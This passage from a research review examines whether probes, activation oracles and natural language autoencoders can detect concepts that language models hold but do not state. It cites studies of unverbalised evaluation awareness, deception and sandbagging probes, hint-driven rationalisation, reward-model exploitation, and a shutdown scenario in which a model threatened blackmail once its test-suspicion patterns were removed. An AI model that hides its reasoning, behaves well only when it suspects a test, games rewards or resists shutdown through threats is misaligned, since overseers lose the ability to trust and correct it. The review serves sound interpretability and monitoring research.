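Sood used a word classifier because a model judge had failed a simple check. The judge was given 40 pairs of descriptions, each with one from a swayed trial and one from an unswayed trial, and had to pick the swayed one. It did very well when Sood added a sentence that named the influence. He then added a word to every swayed description that appeared in none of the unswayed ones. Noticing the word would have given a perfect score, but the judge scored 43.0 per cent on one model's descriptions and 70.5 per cent on the other's. If Sood had relied on the judge, he would have recorded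 many descriptions as showing no sign of the influence when they did.

Sood filled only the cell for the natural-data probe in the four-cell design. The prompts were staged, but the model changed its answers on its own, as in Bazzani and Mossing's broken-tool tasks. He did not train a probe on curated examples of a swayed model, so the experiment does not show whether such a probe would transfer.

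### Failures that come from the scoring or the position

Some evidence for unread concepts is much weaker. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* tested for flattery with 20 prompts. In ten of them, a hint about the user's preference made Qwen3-32B switch its answer, and its written reasoning defended the new answer without mentioning the user. An oracle that read the whole response distinguished these ten from the other ten with an AUROC of 0.60. A linear probe reached 0.77, but on its training examples.

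By Hanley and McNeil's formula, an AUROC of 0.60 with ten examples of each class has a standard error of 0.13, so the 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.35 to 0.85, which includes chance. The probe's score on its own training data is not evidence that the activations hold the concept. Without a held-out score, the study does not fill any of the four cells.

Bauer and colleagues argue that a bad cut-off explains most near-chance results on tasks like this one. Their main example is the flattery task, on which an oracle had an accuracy of 0.50 but an AUROC of 0.83, so accuracy alone would have suggested an unread concept. A bad cut-off doesn't explain the 0.60, which was already an AUROC. But the two results may not conflict, because 0.83 lies inside the interval around 0.60.

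The oracle's failure on the same study's missing-information test is harder to explain by a cut-off. The oracle almost always gave the same classification whether or not a problem was complete. It named the missing fact in none of the 54 incomplete cases, and it reported missing information in 59 per cent of the complete ones. But nobody trained a probe on those fragments, so the model may not have represented the gap at "No, because it's a", in which case the oracle had nothing to find.

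The number of activations an oracle receives also matters. Bauer and colleagues asked an oracle why a model was about to abandon a line of reasoning, and graded its answers from 0 to 5. The average was 1.26 when the oracle received only the last activation and 2.10 when it received the last 50. With 50, it scored higher than a copy of the model that answered from the full text. An auditor who tried only the last activation would have concluded that the oracle couldn't answer.

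Token position also matters for NLAs. When a monitor model reads another agent's transcript to look for cheating, NLA descriptions taken at evenly spaced tokens mostly concern the local text, such as a file path or a command's output. Descriptions tend to reveal more if the auditor asks the monitor whether the agent cheated and reads the activation at the monitor's answer. But the question changes the input, so the monitor may compute something there that it had not represented before.

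Whether a method detects a concept can also depend on the layer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied NLAs to a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit the known biases of reward models, the systems that score answers during training. An NLA trained on a layer just before the model's midpoint produced descriptions that mentioned reward-model bias and sometimes named the fictional study from which the model had learned about it. NLAs trained two thirds of the way through the model's layers named individual biases but never the general idea. Earlier work with another tool had also failed to find the general idea at later layers, so it may be hard to read there for any method.

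Attempts to make a reader more reliable can also leave items unanswered. On the hidden-word task, Bauer and colleagues found that 46.6 per cent of an oracle's single answers were right. They then drew ten answers for each item and kept only the items on which at least eight agreed. This raised accuracy to 94.3 per cent but kept only 19.4 per cent of the items. Correct answers therefore fell from 46.6 to about 18 per cent of all items, a loss of roughly three correct answers in five.

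More training can close some gaps between oracles and linear probes. Bauer and colleagues trained oracles on specific classification tasks, and these oracles consistently matched linear probes but never clearly beat them. On those tasks, the activations already held enough information, and the oracles had fallen short earlier because they hadn't learned to use it.

### Information that a model holds but states badly

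A concept can be read from a model's own answer. In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether models register what a user's request calls for before they reply. They labelled each request on three yes-or-no properties: whether it needs outside information, whether it needs any processing beyond looking something up, and whether it changes something in the world, as a booking does. Their probes read the activation at the last token of the prompt. They then gave the same models a description of the three properties with four worked examples and asked them to label the requests in words.

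Across four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the probes got all three labels right on 92.5 to 94.8 per cent of requests, while the models' own labels were right on 54.4 to 69.5 per cent. For Llama 3.1 8B, only the probe was right on 29.6 per cent of requests, and only the model's stated labels were right on 3.6 per cent.

Much of this gap may arise because the probes learned from 1,600 labelled requests, whereas the models were given four examples of a scheme with some arbitrary rules. For instance, "Find a hotel" counts as changing nothing, even if the user plainly intends to book one. Classifiers trained on the same 1,600 labels, using only the text of the requests, scored between 83.3 and 86.0 per cent, well above the models' own answers. A simple word counter presumably doesn't understand requests better than Llama does, so the training labels must account for a good part of the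 difference. The probes' lead over the best text-only classifier, 7 to 9 points, is a better measure of what the activations add.

Choo and colleagues also wrote 220 requests with misleading wording. One includes the number of cables listed in a report titled "Current Stock" and asks for that number, so the title wrongly suggests that the answer requires live data. The probes' accuracy fell to 58.2–62.3 per cent, and the text-only classifiers' to 35.9–38.6 per cent. The probes' lead grew, which suggests that they use more than vocabulary, though their drop in accuracy suggests that they still rely on it in part. Language models wrote most of the data, so the study covers curated text and tests transfer to new subjects, new benchmarks and deceptive wording.

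Ding and Zhang come closer to a full set of cells. Their causal probe, described earlier, was almost always right on questions whose stated evidence contradicts common sense, but the models' own yes-or-no answers to those questions were right only 35.0 to 52.5 per cent of the time. They also tried a simple lens, which applies the model's final layer directly to an intermediate activation. It scored between 50.0 and 58.3 per cent, so the lens failed to recover what a probe could recover from the same kind of activation.

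On a control task with a random label for each cause-and-effect pair, the probe scored 64 to 69 per cent, above chance because some pairs appeared in both training and test data. The real probe's selectivity, meaning its accuracy minus the control accuracy, was 30 to 36 points.

The probe carried over only partly to CounterBench, a set of causal questions about made-up words.

| Probe, tested on CounterBench | Direct links | Chains of links |
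|---|---|---|
| Trained on common-sense questions, layer 24 | 84.4% | 91.3% |
| Trained on common-sense questions, layer 16 | 50.6% | 60.6% |
| Trained on CounterBench, layer 24 | 98.1% | 98.8% |

If the scores form bell curves and the cut-off sits halfway between them, the transferred probe at layer 24 keeps about half of the available separation for direct links and 60 per cent for chains. These figures are somewhat optimistic because Ding and Zhang chose layer 24 after seeing the results. An auditor who had tested only layer 16 would have concluded that the probe doesn't transfer.

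Rewording the questions had a similar effect. Ding and Zhang put the same questions in five forms, including a passive version and a Chinese one. Probes trained on a single form were at least 95 per cent accurate on new questions in that form, but averaged 67.2 per cent on the other forms, and some scored no better than chance. The models evidently represent the answer in every form, though no single direction works for all of them. The researchers add that their original labels were partly confounded with question format.

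Most of the model's failures to express the concept disappear when the answer format changes. Qwen2.5-7B gave the right causal direction 26 per cent of the time when asked plainly "Did this cause that?", and 99 per cent of the time when it chose between two arrows labelled A and B. The plain question alone would have underestimated what the model could express.

The table sets out the cells that these studies filled. Scores are accuracies unless marked otherwise.

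| Study | Curated probe on curated data | Curated probe on another kind of data | Probe trained on that other kind | Reader, or the model's own answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* | Above 98% | Transfers between prompting conditions | Above 98% on unrelated questions | 35% to 94% |
| Sood | None | None | AUROC 0.683 and 0.859 | AUROC 0.601 and 0.577 |
| *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* | None | None | AUROC 0.77, on its own training data | AUROC 0.60 |
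| Choo and colleagues | 92.5% to 94.8% | 58.2% to 62.3% on misleading wording | None | 54.4% to 69.5% |
| Ding and Zhang | At least 96.9% | 84.4% and 91.3% | 98.1% and 98.8% | 35.0% to 52.5% |

### Recognising a test

No study in the table applies a curated probe to unstaged text. Research on evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, comes closer. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, and it may not mention the test.

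Researchers usually build the probe from pairs of prompts that differ in whether the model is talking to a real user or to an evaluator. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) describes 480 such probes, one for each combination of 80 layers and six training sets. The researchers kept the probe from each set that best separated testing from deployment on part of a published benchmark. They then tested these six further, comparing them with random directions and with classifiers that used only a prompt's length or its special tokens. The comparison with classifiers is necessary because test prompts tend to be longer and more structured than real requests. *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* (2025) uses an existing probe, without retraining it, to guide the rewriting of test prompts into something closer to ordinary requests.

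As an earlier section noted, such probes tend to follow layout. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, a standard probe classified more than 94 per cent of ordinary requests as tests when they were laid out like benchmark questions, at every layer tested. Probes trained on pairs in which layout and purpose varied separately learned to detect the purpose. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) takes a similar precaution by using 16 pairs of prompts matched for style, length and topic. It tests on four separate datasets, one of which consists of real user chats.

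Even the improved probes labelled every prompt from AdvBench and HarmBench, two well-known test sets of harmful requests, as ordinary use. This may not be a failure of the probes, because the label "test" describes where a prompt came from, and the model may not have represented these prompts as tests.

In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly and colleagues got around this problem by training Qwen3.5-27B to add the symbol § to its answer whenever it believes it is being tested, and to stop writing about tests in its reasoning. The symbol labels each prompt independently of its source. It appeared in 99.7 per cent of answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but in only 5.0 per cent on HarmBench, compared with 14.8 per cent on real user chats. If other models react in the same way, the probes that classed HarmBench as ordinary use may have been right about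 what those models believed.

Donnelly and colleagues then tried ten linear probes, 22 ways of scoring the Jacobian lens, and activation oracles. Four probes came from contrasting test and deployment prompts, and six from reasoning in which the original model had mentioned being tested. All the methods used activations from before the symbol appeared, and none reliably predicted that it would appear.

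This looks like an unread concept, because the model goes on to produce the symbol and something in its computation must lead to it. However, the symbol is an imperfect label. When the prompt stated outright that the interaction was a test, the symbol appeared in 94.3 per cent of answers on HarmBench but in only 6.3 per cent on AgentHarm, a set of harmful tasks for agents. The model may therefore recognise a test in agent tasks without marking it, which would lower the score of even a perfect detector. The researchers also fitted every method to the original model, so none could learn what the symbol means. A probe trained on the symbol itself would show whether the activations hold a readable signal that the other methods missed, as in outcome B, or whether no linear probe can find one.

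Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used NLAs to describe the activations at 50 random tokens in each response from the frontier model Claude Opus 4.6, then had a grader check whether any description mentioned a test. The grader agreed with two of the researchers on 97 per cent of 186 descriptions. By this measure, the model showed awareness of being tested in more than 5 per cent of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten it never mentioned a test in its own words. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* reports that the rate was 16 per cent in coding tests that give the model a chance to take destructive actions, and that the model never voiced the suspicion. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* (Dubach, 2026) gives rates of 26 per cent on the coding benchmark SWE-bench and under 1 per cent on real traffic from claude.ai.

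These rates depend heavily on the rule that one description in 50 is enough to flag a transcript. If descriptions were independent, only about 3.5 per thousand would need to mention a test to produce a transcript rate of 16 per cent. The grader also flagged 2 of 50 real transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. With so few transcripts, the true false alarm rate could be anywhere from 1 to 13 per cent, so a reading slightly above 5 per cent means little. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treat the measure as a way to compare evaluations, not as an estimate of how often the model believes it is being tested.

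They checked the measure by having Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more realistic. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all of them. But rewriting also removes cues from the text, so a reader that only reconstructed the prompt would show the same fall. Steering the model's activations without changing the text also moved the measure in the expected direction, which prompt reconstruction alone would not explain.

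One evaluation tests whether a model will resort to blackmail when it learns that an engineer called Kyle is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote that it might be in a test, and the NLA's descriptions mentioned this suspicion less often than the model did. Sampling explains part of the gap. If the written suspicion takes up 1 per cent of a response, 50 random tokens will miss it entirely about 60 per cent of the time. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions of tokens right next to the suspicion didn't mention it either. The text shows that the model produced the thought, but not whether the neighbouring activations also carry it. A probe trained and tested at those positions could answer that.

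## Cases where the concept may really be missing

Bazzani and Mossing scored their readers throughout 500 iterations of training, and every score rose sharply in the first 100. After that, the score for naming a model's secret word kept rising, but two others stayed flat. One measured whether a reader's output showed that a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. The other measured whether it showed the age group of a blog post's author. Changes to the reader's design, such as supplying activations from 28 layers instead of one, did not raise these two scores. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that Qwen3-8B's activations may hold little of this information, in which case the reader already extracts what is there.

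### What a flat score can show

To label the hint items, Bazzani and Mossing had Qwen3-8B answer each final question five times with the misleading square and five times without it. An item counted as influenced if the model chose the marked option with the square and the correct option without it, and as not influenced if the model gave the same wrong answer both ways. They dropped items on which fewer than four of the five answers agreed, which left 438 of each type, matched for difficulty. A language model then read the reader's description of the activation at the last square and estimated the chance that the hint had influenced the answer.

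Bazzani and Mossing report no probe on these activations, so their case that the concept is missing rests on the score staying flat as the reader received more input layers. The score would also stay flat if training never rewarded the reader for mentioning the hint's effect. They trained every version of the reader to help rebuild activations from layer 24, so extra input layers gave it more information but did not add a reward for reporting the hint's influence. Late in training they added a reward for accurate claims, but the judge gave no credit for claims about the model's inner state.

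The position of the activation could also explain the result. At the square, the model has not yet processed any options listed after the marked one, so it may not have computed its final answer. No version of the reader received activations from later tokens.

A natural-data probe on the same 876 items, applied at the square and at the end of the question, would test the claim directly. By Hanley and McNeil's formula, 438 items per class give 80% power to detect a true AUROC of about 0.55. However, the model answers every influenced item correctly without the hint and every other item incorrectly, so the probe could succeed by detecting that the model knows the answer. The control for this is a second probe trained on the same questions without the square. If it does equally well, both probes are detecting knowledge rather than influence.

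For author age, the posts may simply contain little information. Claude Opus 4.8, given the text, was much worse at inferring age than at inferring a book's date or an essay writer's native language. The activations evidently hold some information about age, because Qwen3-8B usually guessed it more accurately from the reader's descriptions than from the post. To measure how much more they hold, researchers could train a text-only classifier and a probe on the same age labels. If both level off near the reader's score, the posts contain little else about age. If the probe does clearly better than the reader, the activations contain age information that the reader missed.

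### Hint probes on the same model

Sood's probes were better than the reader's descriptions at predicting whether pressure had changed an answer, which is a reason to doubt that such information is missing. But Sood used other models, and survey questions that have no right answer.

Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) provide a closer comparison in *Catching rationalization in the act*, which studies Qwen3-8B and two other models. They took questions from four multiple-choice benchmarks and, for every answer option, added a hint that this option was correct, such as an expert's opinion. As in the other studies, they also asked each question without the hint to see what effect it had. They kept only responses whose written reasoning did not mention the hint.

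Their probes were nonlinear and beat linear ones in the same tests. Probes on the activation just before the model began to reason predicted whether it would switch to the hinted option about as well as GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, did after reading all the reasoning. Probes on the activation at the end of the reasoning did better than GPT-5 nano. In that second test, the model had always chosen the hinted option, and the task was to predict whether it would have chosen it without the hint, so the answer itself could not reveal the label.

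This makes it unlikely that Qwen3-8B's activations contain no information about whether a hint changes its answer. However, Mirtaheri and Belkin hinted at both right and wrong options. The hinted option is usually right when the model would have chosen it anyway, and usually wrong when the hint made the model switch to it. Their probes may therefore have detected wrong answers or the model's uncertainty. This clue is absent from Bazzani and Mossing's items, where the answer is wrong in both classes. Scoring the probes only on cases where the hinted option is wrong would show whether they still work without it.

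The probe in *Making LLMs Say What They Think* also detects hint influence in Qwen3-8B, but it uses the activation at the answer letter. By then the text contains both the hint and the chosen option, and a match between them makes influence much more likely. A baseline given only the hinted and chosen options would show how much the activation adds.

### Predicting the effect of a prompt edit

Bazzani and Mossing also cite a broader experiment in support of their view. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether readers help to predict how editing a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Its system, CHIVE, takes prompts, most of them from real user chats, samples 30 responses to each, and looks for unexpected behaviour. It then edits the prompt in various ways and measures how often the behaviour recurs.

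In a reply to a user, Gemma-3-27B gave the range of the function call randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, but the correct range is 2 to 11. When CHIVE renamed the function's parameters from max and min to a and b, the error fell from 26 of 30 responses to 1 of 30. The model had apparently relied on the names instead of working through the arithmetic.

Karvonen and his co-authors used these experiments to build claims that a particular edit changes a particular behaviour. A claim counts as true if the edit changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was at most 15. An AI agent read the original transcript and estimated the probability that each claim was true. Some agents could also query an activation oracle, an NLA or a sparse autoencoder, which breaks an activation into a small number of labelled features. The table gives AUROCs on 1,294 claims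 about Gemma-3-27B.

| What the agent could use | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.814 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
| Transcript and NLA | 0.812 | 0.654 | 0.808 |
| Transcript and sparse autoencoder | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.812 |

No tool helped any agent, and two tools made Gemini perform worse. The result was the same for claims about Qwen3-8B and for larger and smaller numbers of queries.

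Part of the question can already be answered from the transcript. A judge found at least one supporting clue in the NLA's descriptions for 47 per cent of true claims and 30 per cent of false ones. The clues alone gave an AUROC of 0.60, but adding them to the transcript-only predictions raised the AUROC by only 0.001. Karvonen and colleagues also revisited four published cases in which an NLA had revealed the cause of odd behaviour. Two older Claude models, given only a description of each behaviour, named the same cause within three guesses at least 60 per cent of the time. Still, the transcript-only AUROC of 0.81 is well short of 1.0, so a better tool might have improved the predictions.

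The NLA's output also usually included both the feature that the edit would change and the behaviour, but it included a statement that one caused the other for only 3 of 479 true claims. The agents seem to have treated the lack of such a statement as evidence against an effect. When the NLA changed Opus 4.8's answer, the new answer was "this edit has no effect" more than four times in five. Accuracy fell from 73 to 63 per cent on true claims and rose from 74 to 81 per cent on false claims.

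A concept's absence from the NLA's descriptions is hard to interpret. For example, when asked for a small model to run a chatbot, Gemma recommended MiniLM, which cannot generate text. The proposed edit told Gemma that the chatbot must respond in natural language. The NLA's descriptions did not mention the difference between models that generate text and models that only encode it, and the agent correctly concluded that the reminder would not help.

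In the other example, Gemma had to write a script for the headline "Gilligans Island Star Gave The Crew More Than Expected", and it invented a story about secret charity. At the word "Crew", the NLA's description mentioned only a 1960s television show. The agent concluded that the word did not matter, but replacing "Crew" with "Fans" removed the charity story. In the MiniLM example, Gemma may lack the distinction that would have ruled out MiniLM, or it may know the distinction and fail to apply it. A probe trained to separate the names of models that generate text from those that don't could distinguish these two cases.

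A linear probe cannot easily replace the readers across all of CHIVE, because it is trained on one fixed question and each claim involves a different one. Another of the paper's experiments comes close to comparing a natural-data probe with a text-only baseline. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 23,944 claims about its own behaviour, and trained Llama-3.1-8B on the same claims about Qwen. Llama did just as well, even though Qwen could draw on its own activations and Llama had only the text and the labels. The result was the same when they swapped the two models.

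This is the best evidence in the study that the information is missing, at least in any form that such training can extract, but it isn't conclusive. Karvonen and his co-authors suggest that both models may still have been learning the target's general habits, so an advantage from its own activations might appear only with more data. Other researchers had found such an advantage for the same two models on simple hint questions. The highest achievable score is also unknown, since the effects of some edits may be impossible to predict without running the model.

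CHIVE also tests a particular type of concept. In their summary for Anthropic's Alignment Science blog, Karvonen and colleagues note that pre-release audits more often concern what the model believed, for example that its clean-up code was hiding misbehaviour. The behaviours in CHIVE were mostly simpler than those in such audits. Their result is relevant to whether the clerk would have admitted the failed lookup under a different prompt, but much less relevant to whether its activations mark the number as invented.

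### Deception probes in small models

Apollo Research, an AI safety lab, reported that linear probes detected deceptive responses from Llama-3.3-70B with AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999. Another researcher applied similar probes to five open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, using three of Apollo's datasets, which cover role play, insider trading and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test).

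On new examples from their training dataset, the probes had mean AUROCs between 0.88 and 0.91. In the 30 tests on a different dataset, the mean was 0.468. Part of that low average comes from probes trained on role play and tested on sandbagging, which scored between 0.157 and 0.273 on all five models, so they usually ranked deceptive responses below honest ones. The other 25 tests average about 0.52.

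One explanation is that small models have no general concept of deception, but this experiment did not test them on their own deception. Llama-3.3-70B wrote all the responses, and the smaller models only processed them. A sandbagged answer is deceptive because the model that wrote it knew the right answer. A 1B model that does not know the right answer cannot tell a deliberate error from an honest one, so its activations may contain nothing about deception even if it can represent its own deception.

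The probes may also have learned the format of each dataset. The role-play data are free-form conversations, while the sandbagging data are multiple-choice answers. Probes trained and tested on sandbagging had AUROCs of 0.99 or more on every model, even the smallest, which suggests an easy clue in the text. A text-only baseline on each dataset would test for such a clue. If it matched the probes, their high scores within each dataset would be no evidence that the models represent deception. If it did much worse, the activations would hold a separate signal for each dataset, and the probes would be failing only to transfer between them. A further test would use responses that each small model wrote itself.

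The researcher also probed only one layer of each network, a little over a quarter of the way through. Searching over layers might help, although it did not help Kumar's probes, which similarly failed to transfer from one kind of deception to another.

### Whether a model represents that its answer is wrong

The concept closest to the clerk's invention is whether the model is about to give a wrong answer. Kazei trained probes for this on each of three sets of factual questions: samples from the public benchmarks PopQA and TriviaQA, and a benchmark that Kazei designed and Google's Gemini filled with questions. The probes used the activation at the last token of the question, before the model had written anything. Kazei then tested each probe on the other two sets without retraining. The table gives the probes' accuracy in percentage points above always guessing the most common label.

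| Model | Same question set | Different question set | Share of the margin kept | Transfers that beat guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | +18.9 | +15.2 | 81% | 5 of 6 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +13.1 | −7.0 | −54% | 4 of 6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | +8.7 | −1.2 | −14% | 3 of 6 |

On average, the Gemma and Qwen probes did worse than guessing on new questions. Kazei concludes that Gemma's probes learned patterns specific to each set, while Llama's activations carry a sign of correctness that doesn't depend on content.

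Gemma's loss could come from a misplaced cut-off. Most of it occurs in two transfers to PopQA, where about 80 per cent of Gemma's answers were wrong. One of these probes was right only 38.3 per cent of the time, so it must have labelled more than half of the wrong answers as correct. Kazei kept each probe's scaling and cut-off fixed from the original question set, which makes a misplaced cut-off more likely. An AUROC for the same transfers would show whether the cut-off had shifted or the signal was lost.

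Llama's success also has another possible explanation. Llama refused to answer 62.9 per cent of the PopQA questions, compared with 1.7 per cent for Qwen. Kazei's probes treated refusals as not correct, so a general sign that the model is about to refuse could have carried over between the sets. When Kazei dropped the refusals in tests within PopQA and TriviaQA, the probe kept about 83 per cent of its lead over text-only baselines. Repeating the six transfers without refusals would show whether the part of the lead that carries over between sets also remains.

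Qwen's probes had little signal to transfer. Kazei argues that this is unsurprising, since correctness is a relation between an answer and the world, and a model need not represent that relation. Refusing, by contrast, is a decision the model makes, so its activations must reflect it. On Kazei's own benchmark, the probe that separated Qwen's refusals from its wrong answers beat the best text-only baseline by 7.4 points, compared with 2.4 points for correct answers.

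Kazei also used a sparse autoencoder to look for a feature that marks invented answers in Qwen3-1.7B. Of the autoencoder's 32,768 features, one was active on every refusal and corresponded to openings such as "As of my knowledge cutoff". Kazei found no comparable feature for the wrong answers. The strongest candidate was active on only 22 per cent of them and responded to vocabulary about winning awards. Kazei infers that the model invents an answer by default when it lacks a fact, without entering any special state.

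If the model works the same way in the clerk example, the reader's output omits the invention because the model never represented it as invented. However, the autoencoder captured only about half of the variance in these activations, so the other half could contain that information. Other researchers have found that information about truthfulness is concentrated at the tokens of the answer, which Kazei's probes did not use. The deciding test for Qwen is to probe those tokens and compare the results with the same text-only baselines.

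### Whether larger models have concepts that smaller ones lack

A concept that is missing from an 8B model may be present in a stronger one. Some evidence fits this. Claude Opus 4.8 infers an author's age from a post much more accurately than Qwen3-8B does, and Checkervarty's probes for following instructions found a signal in larger models but none in a 1B model. In the deception experiment, the AUROC on role play rose from 0.863 for the 1B Llama model to 0.908 for 3B and 0.936 for 8B, and the difference between the smallest and largest is about three standard errors. All three models processed the same responses with the same labels, so the clues in the wording were identical. But transfer did not improve with size, and the reversal between role play and sandbagging was strongest in the 8B model.

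How a model was trained may matter more than its size. On PopQA, a probe beat the best text-only baseline by 4.4 points for Qwen3-1.7B, 5.8 for Qwen3-4B and 24.9 for Llama 3.2 3B, which is smaller than Qwen3-4B. Kazei points to a stage in Llama 3's training that taught it to refuse questions it would otherwise answer confidently and wrongly. To learn this, a model needs some internal sign of when it is likely to be wrong. The two families differ in many other ways, so Kazei proposes varying the training within a single family.

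A frontier model that falsifies data may therefore have a signal in its activations that a small model lacks, as Claude Opus 4.6 apparently did in Anthropic's example of the falsified score file. But altering a score file is more deliberate than filling in a missing fact, so the comparison with Qwen's wrong answers is loose. A better comparison would run Bazzani and Mossing's broken-tool tasks on several sizes of one model family and train a probe on natural data for each size. Each model would need its own labels, since larger models may invent fewer values or disclose more of those they do invent.

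## Whether the model uses a concept that a probe can find

Suppose the clerk's auditor gets outcome A, in which the curated probe also picks out invented licence numbers in the real logs. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that the model's later layers may still never use the property the probe detects, and the model may be unable to report it. To test whether the model uses the property, researchers change the activation while the model runs and see whether its behaviour changes.

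### Adding, removing and swapping a direction

Let d be the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, so that d·h is the activation's position along it. Three interventions change this position and leave the rest of the activation alone:

- Adding the direction, or steering: h′ = h + αd
- Removing it, or ablation: h′ = h − (d·h)d
- Swapping it between inputs: h′ = h + (p − d·h)d, where p is the position in a matched input of the opposite kind

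Suppose the position is 3 at an invented number and 1 at a matched genuine one. Removing the direction sets the position to 0, which is further from "invented" than the genuine number is. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put such interventions on a single scale. They applied it to single units such as neurons, but it works equally well for a position along d:

λ = (p − m) / ½(a − a′)

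Here a is the original position, a′ the position in the matched input, m their midpoint and p the new position.

| Intervention on the invented number | New position | λ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | +1 |
| Move to the midpoint | 2 | 0 |
| Swap with the genuine number | 1 | −1 |
| Remove the direction | 0 | −2 |
| Steer with α = −4 | −1 | −3 |

Between −1 and +1, the activation stays within the range that the two inputs produce. Outside that range, a change in behaviour may only show that the model reacts to an unusual activation.

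| Intervention | If behaviour changes | If behaviour does not change |
|---|---|---|
| Adding | The direction can drive the behaviour, though it may not normally do so | Later layers ignore the direction, or the layer, position or dose is wrong |
| Removing | The model relied on something along the direction, perhaps only a correlate of the concept | The model did not rely on it, or other components made up for the loss |
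| Swapping | The behaviour follows the value along the direction | The model did not use the value, or other copies of the concept outweighed the change |

The clerk's auditor could measure how often the model's emails report that the lookup failed. If steering towards "invented" makes these reports more common, the direction can affect whether the failure is disclosed. If swapping in the genuine value changes nothing, the model may not use the direction, or the swap may have left another copy of the information intact.

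A change in behaviour after removal can also have a simpler cause. In a blackmail test like the one described earlier, Claude Sonnet 4.5 never threatened the person who planned to shut it down. When Anthropic removed the patterns that the Jacobian lens links to words such as "fake" and "fictional", the model sometimes threatened blackmail. Anthropic took this as a sign that the model had behaved well partly because it suspected a test. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic had invited, Nanda suggests that removing those patterns may just stop the model from writing such words, which in turn affects what it does next. Nanda still expects that some of the effect is real.

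### Later layers can make up for a removed signal

*The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that disabling one attention layer of a language model caused another to compensate. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured this for single attention heads, the units that move information between tokens. If a head adds 0.5 to the score of the correct next token but disabling it lowers the score by only 0.2, later components have made up the other 0.3. In several model families, this repair was partial and varied greatly from token to token. Perhaps 30 per cent of it came from the model's final rescaling step, because disabling a head usually makes the activation shorter and the rescaling then enlarges what remains.

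Ahmad and his co-authors argue that most apparent repair is opposition that was already present before any intervention. They studied true-or-false verdicts in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In each model, one or two neurons carried 53 to 57 per cent of the preference for the correct verdict. Some later units pushed against the verdict even in the untouched model, in proportion to the signal from those neurons. When the researchers weakened the signal, these units opposed it less, which looks like compensation. Of 81 later units, 52 reliably opposed the signal and 16 reliably passed it on.

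This suggests testing several doses between +1 and −1. A real but partly cancelled effect should then appear as a gentle slope, which is easier to tell from noise than a single small difference. A flat line would be good evidence that the model does not use the direction, but not proof, because Rushing and Nanda found signs that later components make up almost completely for the loss of some heads.

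### Reading a concept and using it

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested whether the features that align with a probe are the ones the model uses. They used a sparse autoencoder to break the direction of a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct into features. They ranked these features by how closely they aligned with the probe, and again by how strongly they affected the model's True or False answer. The top 200 features in each ranking had only 22 in common. Removing 54 shared features flipped 27 per cent of the answers. Removing 54 features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6 per cent, and removing random features flipped 1 per cent.

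The 27 per cent is unsurprising, since the researchers chose the shared features partly because the answer was sensitive to them. The 6 per cent is more informative, because the probe's full direction was already known to influence the model's answers, yet most of the features that align best with it had little effect. A direction can therefore pass a steering test because of a small part of what the probe reads.

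In other cases, steering has no effect. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports a direction that told true statements from false ones with perfect accuracy, but steering with small doses of it did not change how often the model answered truthfully in two arms of the experiment.

Developers who use probes as safety monitors often stop testing a direction once it detects a behaviour and steering along it changes that behaviour. A necessity check also removes the direction, which should make the behaviour less common if the model relies on it. One set of experiments applied this check to refusal and flattery in four model families. On Gemma-2, removing the refusal direction found by subtracting averages raised the refusal rate by 3 percentage points, while removing the one found by logistic regression lowered it. For flattery on Llama-3, only the direction found by subtracting averages passed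 the check. The Gemma result is likely because averages also reflect incidental differences, such as formality or length, so removing that direction leaves much of the refusal signal in place. The check tests one linear direction at one layer, and it does not distinguish an unused direction from one that later layers restore.

### Intent that a model registers but ignores

*They Infer What You Meant* (Kwon, 2026) gives the clearest case of a probe that transfers to new text and a direction that changes behaviour. It studies messages in which someone shares a thing they have made and wants either recognition or criticism. The messages in each pair end with identical words, such as "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse", and only the opening shows what the sender wants. A probe on Qwen2.5-3B's layer 24 activation just before the reply was always right, even on phrasings left out of its training,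 while a word classifier scored 48 per cent.

The model still often offered feedback to people who wanted recognition. It honoured their wish in 65 per cent of 60 such messages. Steering along the probe's direction at layer 30 raised this to 98 per cent, but steering at layer 24, where the probe was perfect, raised it only to 67 per cent. An auditor who had steered only at the probe's best layer would have concluded that the direction had no influence.

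Kwon then applied the probe and the steering direction, both fitted only on templates, to 23 hand-written messages such as "just got back from my first 5k, didn't stop once". The probe classified all 23 correctly, and steering raised the rate at which the model honoured the intent from 0.62 to 1.00.

With only 23 messages, a probe that gets every one right could still have a true accuracy as low as 85 per cent. The rate of 0.62 covers only messages that sought recognition, and Kwon does not say how many of the 23 did. If 13 did, steering changed five replies, and five changes in the same direction would happen by chance about one time in 16. Kwon calls the result a smoke test, and the messages are not naturalistic because Kwon wrote them.

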